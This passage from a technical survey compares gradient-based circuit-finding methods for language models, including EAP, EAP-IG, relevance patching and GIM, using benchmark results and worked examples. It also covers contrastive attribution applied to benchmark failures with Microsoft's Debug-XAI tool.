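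Blending the embeddings changes every component's activations at once, so the same *K* forward and backward passes can score all connections. The version of integrated gradients that Zhang and Wang tested needs a separate path for each head.

EAP-IG needs few steps, although integrated gradients normally takes 20 to 300 for an accurate result. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks and found similar faithfulness for any number above two. They chose five to be safe, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. A simpler method, averaging the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, did about as well as EAP-IG on five of six tasks. Having gradients from more than one point therefore seems to matter more than computing an accurate average along the path.

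The blends also make it possible to use KL divergence, because its gradient isn't zero on a blended prompt. KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities differ from those of the intact model. On the clean prompt it is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero.

Because of the shared path, EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component in an otherwise clean model. Suppose two components, *x* and *y*, are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table gives the score of *x* in two simple models.

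| Model | Exact patch | EAP | EAP-IG, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: M = xy | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Either is enough: M = x + y − xy | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

EAP matches the exact patching effect in both models, and EAP-IG doesn't. But the EAP-IG scores of *x* and *y* add up to the full change in the metric when everything is corrupted, which is a drop of 1 in each model. EAP-IG divides a joint effect between the components that share it. In the second model, it detects a component that exact patching misses because the other component compensates. Beyond the first layer, the scores rarely add up this exactly, because real activations don't move in straight lines as the embeddings change. Using more steps still won't make EAP-IG converge on the exact patching effect, which the curvature correction is meant to approximate.

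The measurements in GPT-2 small fit this account. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with exact patching than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task. But its ranking of all connections matched the exact ranking less closely than EAP's did, and was better only among roughly the top 50. EAP-IG's circuits were still at least about as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and much more faithful on subject-verb agreement.

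Exact patching did better on the indirect-object task. Its circuits soon passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those of EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at 0.6 with the logit difference as the metric. When the model had to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and exact patching didn't. Hanna and colleagues warn that the EAP-IG circuit may have reached this score by missing heads that work against the right answer.

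### Results on a shared benchmark

Faithfulness depends on the size of the circuit, so a method can look good at one size and bad at another. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and combines the results into two scores. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve of faithfulness against circuit size and a line at 1, so 0 is best. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the same curve, and higher is better.

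The next table gives CMD scores for two models on indirect objects, one on simple multiple-choice questions, and one on difficult school science questions. The pass counts are for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small. The activation version of EAP-IG blends the activations of one layer at a time instead of the embeddings, so it needs a separate set of passes for each layer.

| Method | Passes | GPT-2 small, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, science |
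|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | 32,491 forward | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | About 5 of each | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, activation version | About 60 of each | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching of components | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

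Exact patching performed best in GPT-2 small but far worse than the approximations in Qwen2.5-0.5B. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because its long run time forced them to use fewer examples. If so, approximate scores averaged over many prompts were more useful than exact scores from a few. Patching one connection at a time also ignores interactions between connections.

Circuits built from whole components did badly partly because the benchmark counts all of a component's outgoing connections towards a circuit's size, so these circuits reach the size limit quickly.

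EAP-IG's extra passes clearly improve CPR but not CMD. Its CPR was higher than EAP's in all 11 of the benchmark's combinations of model and task, while its CMD was better in four, equal in four and worse in three. On indirect objects in Gemma-2-2B, its CPR was 3.20, compared with 1.29 for EAP. A CPR that high is possible only if the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. CPR is therefore suitable for finding the parts that help with a task, and CMD for explaining what the model does, including its mistakes.

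Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they didn't have to rely on a hand-made guess at one. They measured the probability that a connection in the circuit scores higher than one outside it. This was 0.81 for the activation version of EAP-IG, 0.73 for EAP, 0.71 for ordinary EAP-IG, and only 0.28 for exact patching, which is worse than chance. One artificial model isn't enough to settle how the methods rank, but like the other results, this one shows that exact scores don't guarantee a good circuit.

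The benchmark became a public competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. The leaders in November 2025 built on EAP scores instead of replacing them:

- The strongest CMD results came from a method that scores the connections with EAP-IG on repeated resamples of the prompts and discards those whose scores change sign. It then reserves part of the circuit for connections with positive scores. It reached 0.02 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where plain EAP had 0.09.
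- The strongest CPR results came from averaging the scores of EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and a slower method that learns which connections to remove. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this gave 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG and 2.30 for exact patching.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner. They didn't compare run times, and the teams left many combinations of model and task untested, so the scores don't show how much computation each improvement took.

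### A task where the approximations failed

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models make mistakes with closing brackets in Python code. They needed circuits for prompts that call for one to four closing brackets, in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, EAP and similar approximations did not produce reasonably faithful circuits, so they patched attention heads exactly and kept all the MLP layers.

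They mention the failure in one sentence and give no scores, so it is hard to tell whether the estimates were at fault. Their exact results suggest that some of these behaviours may have no small circuit of heads for any scoring method to find. They counted a head at each token position separately and looked for the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. For two brackets, Pythia-6.9B needed only 5 heads, but GPT-2 XL needed 8,179. For a researcher with a new task, it is therefore worth measuring an EAP circuit's faithfulness before interpreting it.

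### Do circuits stay the same?

A faithful circuit may still be a poor description of a task if it changes from one prompt to the next, or if the same circuit appears for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for both problems in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of six tasks, they scored components on 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, which changes the rules of the backward pass. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of its prompts.

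When the components were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits were consistent across prompts, with the task circuit covering a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit under EAP-IG. But the circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers, which made up over 90% of the EAP-IG circuits in the two Gemma models.

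The result was the opposite for single neurons. Removing a task's own neurons hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but the task circuit covered only 3.9% of the median prompt's circuit.

Li and Subramani found that the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG and relevance patching circuits for the same task had only 0.23. At least one of the methods must be misleading about which components a task depends on.

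These circuits are sets of components. Circuits made of connections may be more specific, because two tasks can use the same MLP layers but link them differently. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks always shared at least a quarter of their components, but often only 5–15% of their connections. Sharing components also didn't make circuits interchangeable. The circuit for naming categories had a faithfulness of 0.61 on naming a capital's country, but the circuit for naming a capital's country had a faithfulness of 0.2 on naming categories.

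Some variation may come from the model itself. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, scored about 79,000 connections in Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in the number of digits in each operand. The scores fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with it second, and the model's accuracy on the two orders could differ by more than 20 percentage points. A model that had fully learned addition would treat both orders alike. The change in the circuit therefore probably reflects a real difference in how the model works, which averaging over all 64 kinds of problem would hide.

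### Finding circuits without corrupted prompts

EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted version of every prompt, and the choice of corruption can change the resulting circuit. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced Spectral Circuit Analysis, which uses paraphrases instead.

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 prompts for a task.
2. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's parameters for every paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each prompt.
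3. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, find the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in these gradients, using a singular value decomposition.
4. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its group point the same way.

Averaging should cancel the effects of wording and preserve what the paraphrases have in common. For many tasks, the method still needs a contrast at the output, because the loss compares a correct answer with a wrong one.

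On six tasks in GPT-2 small, the new method ranked heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG. Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings by patching the highest-ranked heads with corrupted activations and measuring how quickly the behaviour disappeared, so the evaluation did need corrupted prompts. On four of the tasks, the new method beat all versions of EAP for circuits of up to ten heads. On the indirect-object task, its top ten heads all belonged to the hand-made circuit, as did EAP-IG's.

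Writing paraphrases may take less work than designing matched pairs, but the method doesn't reduce computation. It needs 500 forward and backward passes per task and, unlike attribution patching, must compute parameter gradients. Storing a hundred of these gradients for a model with 8 billion parameters would take about 3 terabytes at 32-bit precision, although software could process them one layer at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Their method scores heads and MLP matrices, not the connections between them.

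## Relevance patching: changing the rules of the backward pass

AtP*, the curvature correction and EAP-IG improve on attribution patching by doing more computation. Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead changes the rules of the backward pass. Like attribution patching, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 Large, it raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects for MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. But its backward pass no longer computes the model's gradient, so the reason to trust its estimates is how well they agree with exact patching in tests.

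### Sharing out a score

RelP takes its rules from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues published in 2015 to identify which pixels influenced an image classifier's decision. LRP starts with one number at the output, such as a logit difference. It divides this number, called relevance, among the activations in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then divides each share the same way, layer by layer, down to the input. The rules are designed to keep the total relevance the same at every layer, a property called conservation.

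Suppose the metric is 2*a* + 3*b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. The metric equals 8, and LRP assigns 2 of this to *a* and 6 to *b*. Each share is the activation multiplied by a propagation coefficient, ρ, and here the coefficients are 2 and 3. These are also the gradients, because the simplest LRP rule matches an ordinary backward pass for a linear step. (If the step also adds a constant, part of the total goes to the constant, so conservation is only approximate.) The two methods differ at nonlinear steps, where LRP holds part of the calculation constant so that the rest becomes linear.

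RelP uses the attribution patching formula with the coefficient in place of the gradient:

effect ≈ ρ · d,

where *d* is still the corrupted activation minus the clean one. The forward pass doesn't change. The software marks certain values as constants and then runs a normal backward pass.

Conservation guarantees less in RelP than in ordinary LRP. It ensures that the clean activations, multiplied by their coefficients, add up to the metric on the clean prompt. But the effect of patching a whole layer also depends on the metric on the corrupted prompt, which RelP estimates correctly only if the coefficients computed on the clean prompt also work for the corrupted one.

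### Normalisation by hand

Normalisation layers divide the residual stream by a measure of its size, and the LRP rule holds this divisor constant. Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the layer divides it by its length, and the metric is 10 times the first number in the result. The length is 5, so the metric is 6. The table compares three patches.

| Replacement for (3, 4) | Exact effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
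|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −12 | −7.68 | −12 |
| (0, 4) | −6 | −3.84 | −6 |
| (3, 0) | 4 | 3.84 | 0 |

The gradient is (1.28, −0.96). Its first entry is small because raising the first number also raises the divisor, which cancels part of the gain. Multiplying the gradient by the activations gives 3.84 and −3.84, which add up to 0 although the metric is 6. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. With the divisor fixed at 5, the coefficients are (2, 0) and the products are 6 and 0, which add up to the metric.

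The first patch leaves the length at 5, so holding the divisor constant gives the exact answer. In the last row, the patch affects the metric only by changing the divisor, so RelP misses the effect completely. The rule should therefore work best when the stream has a similar length on both prompts, which is more likely when the prompts are matched than when a researcher deletes a component.

### Activation functions, gates and attention

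GELU and SiLU, two common activation functions, multiply their input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. LRP holds this factor constant, which removes the part of the gradient that comes from the factor changing. That part can mislead when a patch changes the input by a large amount. At an input of −2, for example, SiLU has a slope of −0.09. A patch that raises the input to 2 increases the output by 2.00, but attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.36. RelP estimates a rise of 0.48, which has the right sign but is far too small.

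Many newer models also have gated MLPs, which multiply two vectors computed from the same input. The gradient of a product includes a term for each factor, so it can count the input's contribution twice. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), another version of the GIM paper, illustrates this with factors of 4*X* and 5*X*. At *X* = 3 their product is 180, but the gradient implies that setting *X* to zero would lower it by 360. The half-rule fixes this by holding half of the product constant, which halves the gradient.

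| Change in *X* | True change in the product | Gradient | Half-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −180 |
| 3 to 1 | −160 | −240 | −120 |
| 3 to 2.9 | −11.8 | −12 | −6 |

The half-rule is exact when the replacement is zero, but it gives only half the true effect when the change is small. The gradient is accurate for small changes and double-counts the effect when the replacement is zero. Patching between two prompts usually falls between these cases, where neither method is exact. Edin and colleagues also point out that a component may feed one factor much more than the other. If it feeds only one, the gradient counts it only once, so halving introduces an error.

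An attention head's output depends on its input through both the information it copies and the attention weights that determine where it copies from. The LRP rule holds these weights constant. This restores conservation and avoids the unreliable gradients of saturated attention, but it also misses the effect of any component that works by changing where a later head attends, as some heads in the indirect-object circuit do to the Name Movers.

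Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list this rule but didn't use it in their experiments. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. Both groups developed the method at the same time and call it RelP, so results under that name can come from two different backward passes.

### Agreement with exact patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with attribution patching on the same 100 indirect-object prompt pairs and the same eight models, which range from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The corrupted prompts swap the two people's roles, and the metric is the logit difference. The table gives each method's correlation with exact patching effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

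| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.961 / 0.982 | 0.551 / 0.993 | 0.671 / 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 / 0.986 | 0.507 / 0.967 | 0.728 / 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
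| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.933 / 0.965 | 0.717 / 0.981 | 0.684 / 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.230 / 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.391 / 0.769 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. It improved most on MLP outputs and the residual stream, where attribution patching was weakest. In GPT-2 small, RelP also corrected the poor estimates for the first MLP layer.

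For attention outputs, the correlation changed by no more than 0.032 in six of the eight models, and in GPT-2 small it fell slightly. The main exception is GPT-2 Large, where it rose from 0.461 to 0.965. Since these experiments used no special rule for attention, the improvement must come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions in later layers.

RelP is much less accurate on the largest model, Qwen2-7B, where its correlations correspond to only 30–39% of the variation in exact effects. This clearly improves on attribution patching, but RelP would still rank many components in the wrong order, and researchers most need an approximation for large models. It is unclear whether size is the cause, because Qwen2-7B is the only model tested with more than 3 billion parameters.

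The test's correlations also ignore scale, so estimates that are all half the true size would still score 1. The components tested were whole layer outputs, for which exact patching takes relatively little compute. The correlations therefore don't show how well RelP estimates the effects of single heads or neurons.

### Circuits of features and neurons

Circuits provide some evidence on smaller units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used SAE features in Pythia-70M to find circuits for subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "has" or "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They scored the features on 300 examples and tested the circuits on 100 new ones, leaving out the first third of the model's layers.

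RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, although RelP needs only one backward pass. When the circuits consisted of neurons instead of features, RelP's were somewhat more faithful than those from integrated gradients. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

Arora and colleagues found a much smaller gap between features and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The definition of a neuron may explain part of the difference. Their circuits were about 100 times smaller when they used the values inside the MLP, just after the activation function, instead of the MLP's outputs. With RelP, about 200 of these inner neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the behaviour. RelP beat ten-step integrated gradients for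 almost every type of unit, though not for SAE features of the residual stream.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) used RelP to shortlist neurons in Pythia-1B before testing them causally. RelP and integrated gradients agreed on 44 of their top 50 neurons, and both ranked all 18 neurons of the final circuit in their top 35. This is encouraging, but RelP had supplied the candidates, so the circuit couldn't include a neuron it had missed. According to the study, its version of RelP also gives too little weight to neurons that act through later MLPs.

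Li and Subramani found much less agreement. In their five models, RelP and EAP-IG scores for heads and MLP layers had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. The two studies used different versions of integrated gradients, which probably explains part of the contrast. The Pythia-1B study moved one neuron at a time and kept everything else at its clean value, which approximates an exact patch. EAP-IG moves the whole input at once, so it measures something different.

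### An altered model

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as computing the gradient of a replacement model, which gives the same output as the original on the clean prompt but responds differently to changes. For example, its divisors stay fixed, and in their version its attention does too.

As a patch gets smaller, attribution patching's error is mathematically guaranteed to become negligible relative to the effect. RelP has no such guarantee, as the half-rule shows. It also has no remainder term that a researcher could bound or correct with curvature. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call RelP more faithful, they mean that it agreed better with exact patching on one task and found good circuits on another. Both results are good reasons to try RelP, but researchers still need a sample of exact patches for each new model or task.

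Both groups avoided part of this problem by testing circuits on the original model. If a circuit reproduces the behaviour there, it doesn't matter that the scores used to find it came from an altered model.

### GIM and its opposite results

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, also changes the backward pass, but to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together instead of one at a time. It combines a fixed normalisation divisor and halved products with a new treatment of attention.

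| Operation | RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | RelP, Arora and colleagues | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Divisor fixed | Divisor fixed | Divisor fixed |
| Activation functions | Factor fixed | Factor fixed | Ordinary gradient |
| Gated MLPs | Halved | Halved | Halved |
| Attention weights | Ordinary gradient | Fixed | Softened gradient |

The softened gradient targets attention self-repair, in which two tokens with the same information compensate for each other. Suppose their attention weights are 0.49 each and a third, irrelevant token has 0.02. The gradient for either of the first two scores is proportional to that token's weight times the third token's weight, a product of only 0.0098. During the backward pass, GIM recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which evens out the weights to about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The product rises to about 0.042, so GIM attributes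 more importance to both tokens.

When Edin and colleagues used GIM to score connections on the MIB benchmark, its average CPR was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. It had the highest CPR in 10 of 11 combinations of model and task. The exception was the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, where exact patching scored higher. But GIM was comparable to EAP-IG on CMD, which measures how closely a circuit matches the full model. They suggest that GIM is better at telling helpful connections from harmful ones, which improves CPR but not CMD.

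The attention change may contribute less to these results than the other two. Edin and colleagues removed each change in turn in a related test, which replaced the input tokens that the method scored highest and measured how far the output fell. With Gemma-2-2B on questions about Wikipedia articles, the result was 0.59 for full GIM, 0.53 without the attention change, 0.37 without the fixed divisor and 0.09 without the halving. Removing the halving lowered the result for all five models on all six datasets.

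Zhang and Wang found the opposite when they compared GIM's scores with the exact effects of patching single attention heads. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its error on the five most important heads was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. GIM also ranked heads less accurately, so the problem wasn't just the scale of its scores. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, it found 24% of the top five heads, while attribution patching found 46%.

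These numbers may not be a fair test of GIM as published. Zhang and Wang mention only the softmax change when they describe their version, so it may lack the two changes that seemed to matter most. In a separate comparison on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, they report that GIM reduced the error for heads from 4.4% to 2.6%.

Still, a method could plausibly do well on circuits and badly on single heads. When two heads can replace each other, a method that credits both misjudges the effect of patching either one alone, but it correctly flags two heads that a circuit may need. Edin and colleagues say that the choice between individual and joint effects depends on the causal question.

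The choice of method therefore depends on what the researcher wants to measure. For a shortlist of heads to patch one at a time, the evidence favours attribution patching over GIM. For a circuit that performs a task as strongly as possible, GIM is a good choice and takes about as much computation as EAP. If the circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, GIM has shown no clear advantage over EAP-IG except that it needs fewer passes.

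## Contrastive attribution applied to benchmark failures

Researchers have mostly tested gradient methods on short prompts written for the purpose. In April 2026, Rongyuan Tan and others at Microsoft and the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) applied one such method, contrastive attribution, to mistakes that language models make on ordinary benchmarks, including agent tasks with inputs averaging 12,374 tokens. Contrastive attribution explains why a model preferred a wrong token to a correct one. The researchers couldn't describe most failures as a choice between two tokens, but the method accounted for many of those they could. They released the code as Microsoft's *Debug-XAI*.

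### Why "barking" and not "crying"

Explaining decisions by contrast is an older idea than language models. According to *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), people usually explain why an event P happened rather than an alternative Q, called the foil, even if nobody mentions Q. Yin and Neubig (2022) applied this idea to next-word prediction in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*.

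Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". An ordinary gradient explanation attributes this prediction mostly to "from", which rules out words like "bark" but fits "crying" and "walking" just as well. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the explanation highlighted "dog". For "barking" rather than "walking", it highlighted "stop", which suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

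Their gradient version scores each input word as

score = x · ∇(logit of "barking" − logit of the foil),

where *x* is the word's embedding. This takes one backward pass, however long the sentence. They also tried erasing each word in turn, as in leave-one-out attribution, but left this out of their largest analysis because of the computation. That analysis had 800 million explanations, and even with gradients it took about 48 hours on eight GPUs.

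The explanations slightly helped ten graduate students guess which of two words GPT-2 would choose. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient explanation and 65.6% with a contrastive one. But when GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, contrastive explanations raised their accuracy only to 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. On grammar tests, contrastive explanations were better at finding the word that determined the right answer, but only when the model answered correctly. The original evidence for the method was therefore weakest for mistakes, the cases to which the Microsoft team applied it.

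A contrast also adds little when there are few possible outputs. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found almost perfect agreement between contrastive and ordinary explanations of sentiment classifiers. With only two classes, evidence for one is evidence against the other. They also found little difference between the two kinds of explanation when the classes were five medical occupations. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a contrast has more to remove.

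### From the wrong token back to the input

The last step of a language model multiplies its final hidden state, the vector at the last token, by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If *h* is that hidden state after normalisation, and *w* is a token's row, the quantity to explain is

Δ = logit(wrong) − logit(correct) = (w_wrong − w_correct) · h.

Suppose *h* is (2, 1), the wrong token's row is (3, 1) and the correct token's row is (2, 2). The logits are 7 and 6, so Δ is 1. The difference between the rows is (1, −1), so the first number in *h* adds 2 to Δ and the second subtracts 1.

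A backward pass then carries this difference through the layers to the input. The Microsoft team used an efficient form of AttnLRP inspired by *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods* (2025). AttnLRP is a version of relevance propagation that also passes relevance through attention weights. The relevance score of a hidden state is the dot product of its activation and its modified gradient. A positive score means the hidden state supports the wrong token, and a negative score means it supports the correct one.

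Unlike patching, contrastive attribution doesn't require a corrupted prompt; the researcher only has to name a better token. This is an advantage for an agent's log of 12,000 tokens, because it would be hard to write a second log that differed only in the cause of the failure. But the method doesn't run an intervention, so a high score for an instruction doesn't establish what the model would have written without that instruction.

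### A graph of influences between layers

One backward pass scores every hidden state, but doesn't show which earlier states gave a later one its relevance. Finding the connections takes more work:

1. Run the first backward pass from Δ and store the gradient at every hidden state.
2. Pick one hidden state in a later layer and multiply its activation by its stored gradient, treating the gradient as a constant. This gives a single number, the state's relevance.
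3. Run another backward pass from that number to an earlier layer, and multiply each activation there by its new gradient. The results show how much relevance came from each earlier token.

Steps 2 and 3 need a separate backward pass for every later hidden state, because a single pass from several states would mix their sources. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so an input of 12,374 tokens would need about 346,000 of these passes, although each has to go back only as far as the earlier layer.

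The team reduced the number of passes by copying the earlier layer's states several times into a batch and starting from a different state in the later layer for each copy. With *n* tokens and a batch of *B*, each pair of layers needs *n/B* batched passes, rounded up, instead of *n*. They credit the idea to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a library that builds similar graphs from learned features. *ADAG* (2026) also batches gradient computations to trace circuits in Llama 3.1 8B.

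The table gives the team's timings for Qwen3-0.6B on one A100 GPU.

| Input length | No batching | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens | 0.26 s | 0.05 s | 0.02 s |
| 252 tokens | 1.26 s | 0.14 s | 0.09 s |
| 754 tokens | 2.63 s | 0.77 s | 0.63 s |
| 1,508 tokens | 6.23 s | 2.67 s | 3.45 s |

As with patching, batching helps less on long inputs. It sped up the shortest input about 13-fold but the longest at most 2.3-fold, and on the longest a batch of 16 was slower than a batch of 8. Memory use grew in proportion to batch size, from 89 megabytes to 1.3 gigabytes at 1,508 tokens.

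Microsoft says the method makes graphs of more than 10,000 tokens tractable, but these timings only cover inputs up to about an eighth of the average GAIA2 length. In Qwen3-8B, doubling the input from 754 to 1,508 tokens raised the time from 3.0 to 13.3 seconds. If time grows with the square of the length, the average GAIA2 input of 12,374 tokens would take about 15 minutes, which is practical for studying one failure but not thousands.

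Pruning makes the graph readable. The team drops hidden states whose relevance is below 0.01 in absolute value. Between each pair of layers, it then keeps the strongest connections until they account for 85% of their total strength. If five connections have strengths of 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4, it keeps the first three. Finally, it removes everything with no path to the last token in the last layer. The software also lets users start with whole hidden states and examine neurons only where the first graph leaves a question unanswered.

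### Finding a pair of tokens

The team collected failures from four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model obeys formatting instructions, MATH contains mathematics problems, EvalPlus tests Python programming, and GAIA2 puts an agent in a simulated environment with tools such as email and a calendar. Most failures came from small Qwen3 models. The team turned off the models' thinking mode except on GAIA2, so the results are less informative about mistakes that arise in long chains of reasoning.

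For each failure, four language models each proposed a token as the first wrong one, and human annotators checked the proposal when at least two models agreed. The annotators then looked through the failing model's ten most likely tokens for one that would plausibly lead to a better answer. If they found none, they tried the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they could choose a token themselves.

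Only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded a clean pair. The next table shows why the rest did not, with each reason given as a percentage of all failures.

| Reason | IFEval | MATH | EvalPlus | GAIA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output never ended | 17.3% | 6.7% | 0% | 12% |
| No identifiable wrong token | 0% | 6.7% | 43.3% | 5% |
| No suitable alternative token | 67.3% | 37.7% | 36.8% | 68% |
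| Logit difference failed the threshold | 1.9% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |

These exclusions leave between 14% and 36% of failures, slightly fewer than the headline figures. On either count, most failures never reached the attribution stage. Those that did are also unlikely to be typical, since one better token could plausibly have avoided them. An agent that misunderstands a task may fail without making such a mistake.

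The team suggests that it could relax the requirement. In 12 cases, it tried three other alternatives for each wrong token, and on average 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most favoured the wrong answer stayed the same. This makes the explanations look stable, but it could also mean that much of each explanation concerns the wrong token in general rather than the particular contrast. In Yin and Neubig's example, by comparison, a new foil changed the explanation from "dog" to "stop".

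### What the explanations showed

A heatmap of the input tokens was enough to explain most of the clean failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Many of those on MATH remained unexplained even with a graph. Across IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH, the heatmap alone explained 34 of the 57 clean failures. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the input.

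One IFEval prompt asks for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas. Qwen3-0.6B begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma, where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The heatmap shows that the word "commas" in the prompt doesn't count against writing a comma in Qwen3-0.6B, but clearly does in Qwen3-4B. The finding is useful because it locates the problem in how the model handles the instruction, which a developer could reword.

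The heatmap doesn't help explain one MATH failure. After "(1.0175)²⁰ ≈ 1.4", Qwen3-0.6B writes "0" instead of "1". The true value is about 1.415. The model has the right question and numbers but gets the arithmetic wrong, so no input token caused the error. The team thinks an explanation would have to trace the calculation through individual neurons, which its graphs of whole hidden states don't do.

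Graphs helped in some cases where the heatmap didn't. In one, Qwen3-0.6B should have started its answer with a double angle bracket but wrote "First". The logit difference was 5.25, which made the wrong token about 190 times as likely as the right one. The brackets in the prompt counted in favour of the right token. According to the graph, support for the bracket jumped at layer 16, but "First" gained more in layers 18, 20 and 23. This shows which layers produced the error, although it is less clear why.

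Whether an explanation was informative was a matter of judgement. Before the two annotators discussed their categories, they agreed on the outcome for 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% after the discussion, partly because the annotators then shared a convention. Microsoft hasn't released the prompts or the models' outputs, so other researchers can't easily repeat the labelling.

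### Larger models and later checkpoints

The team then ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of Qwen3-0.6B, and in most cases the larger models ranked the correct token above the wrong one. As model size increased, total relevance became more negative, and the instructions went from not counting against the wrong token to clearly counting against it. When a larger model repeated the mistake, the scores hardly changed. The team concludes that the larger models improve for the right reasons.

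That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Relevance propagation divides up the logit difference, so when a model switches to the correct token, the total relevance tends to turn negative whatever the reason. The change in the instructions' share is more informative, since the model could have corrected the mistake by relying on other parts of the text.

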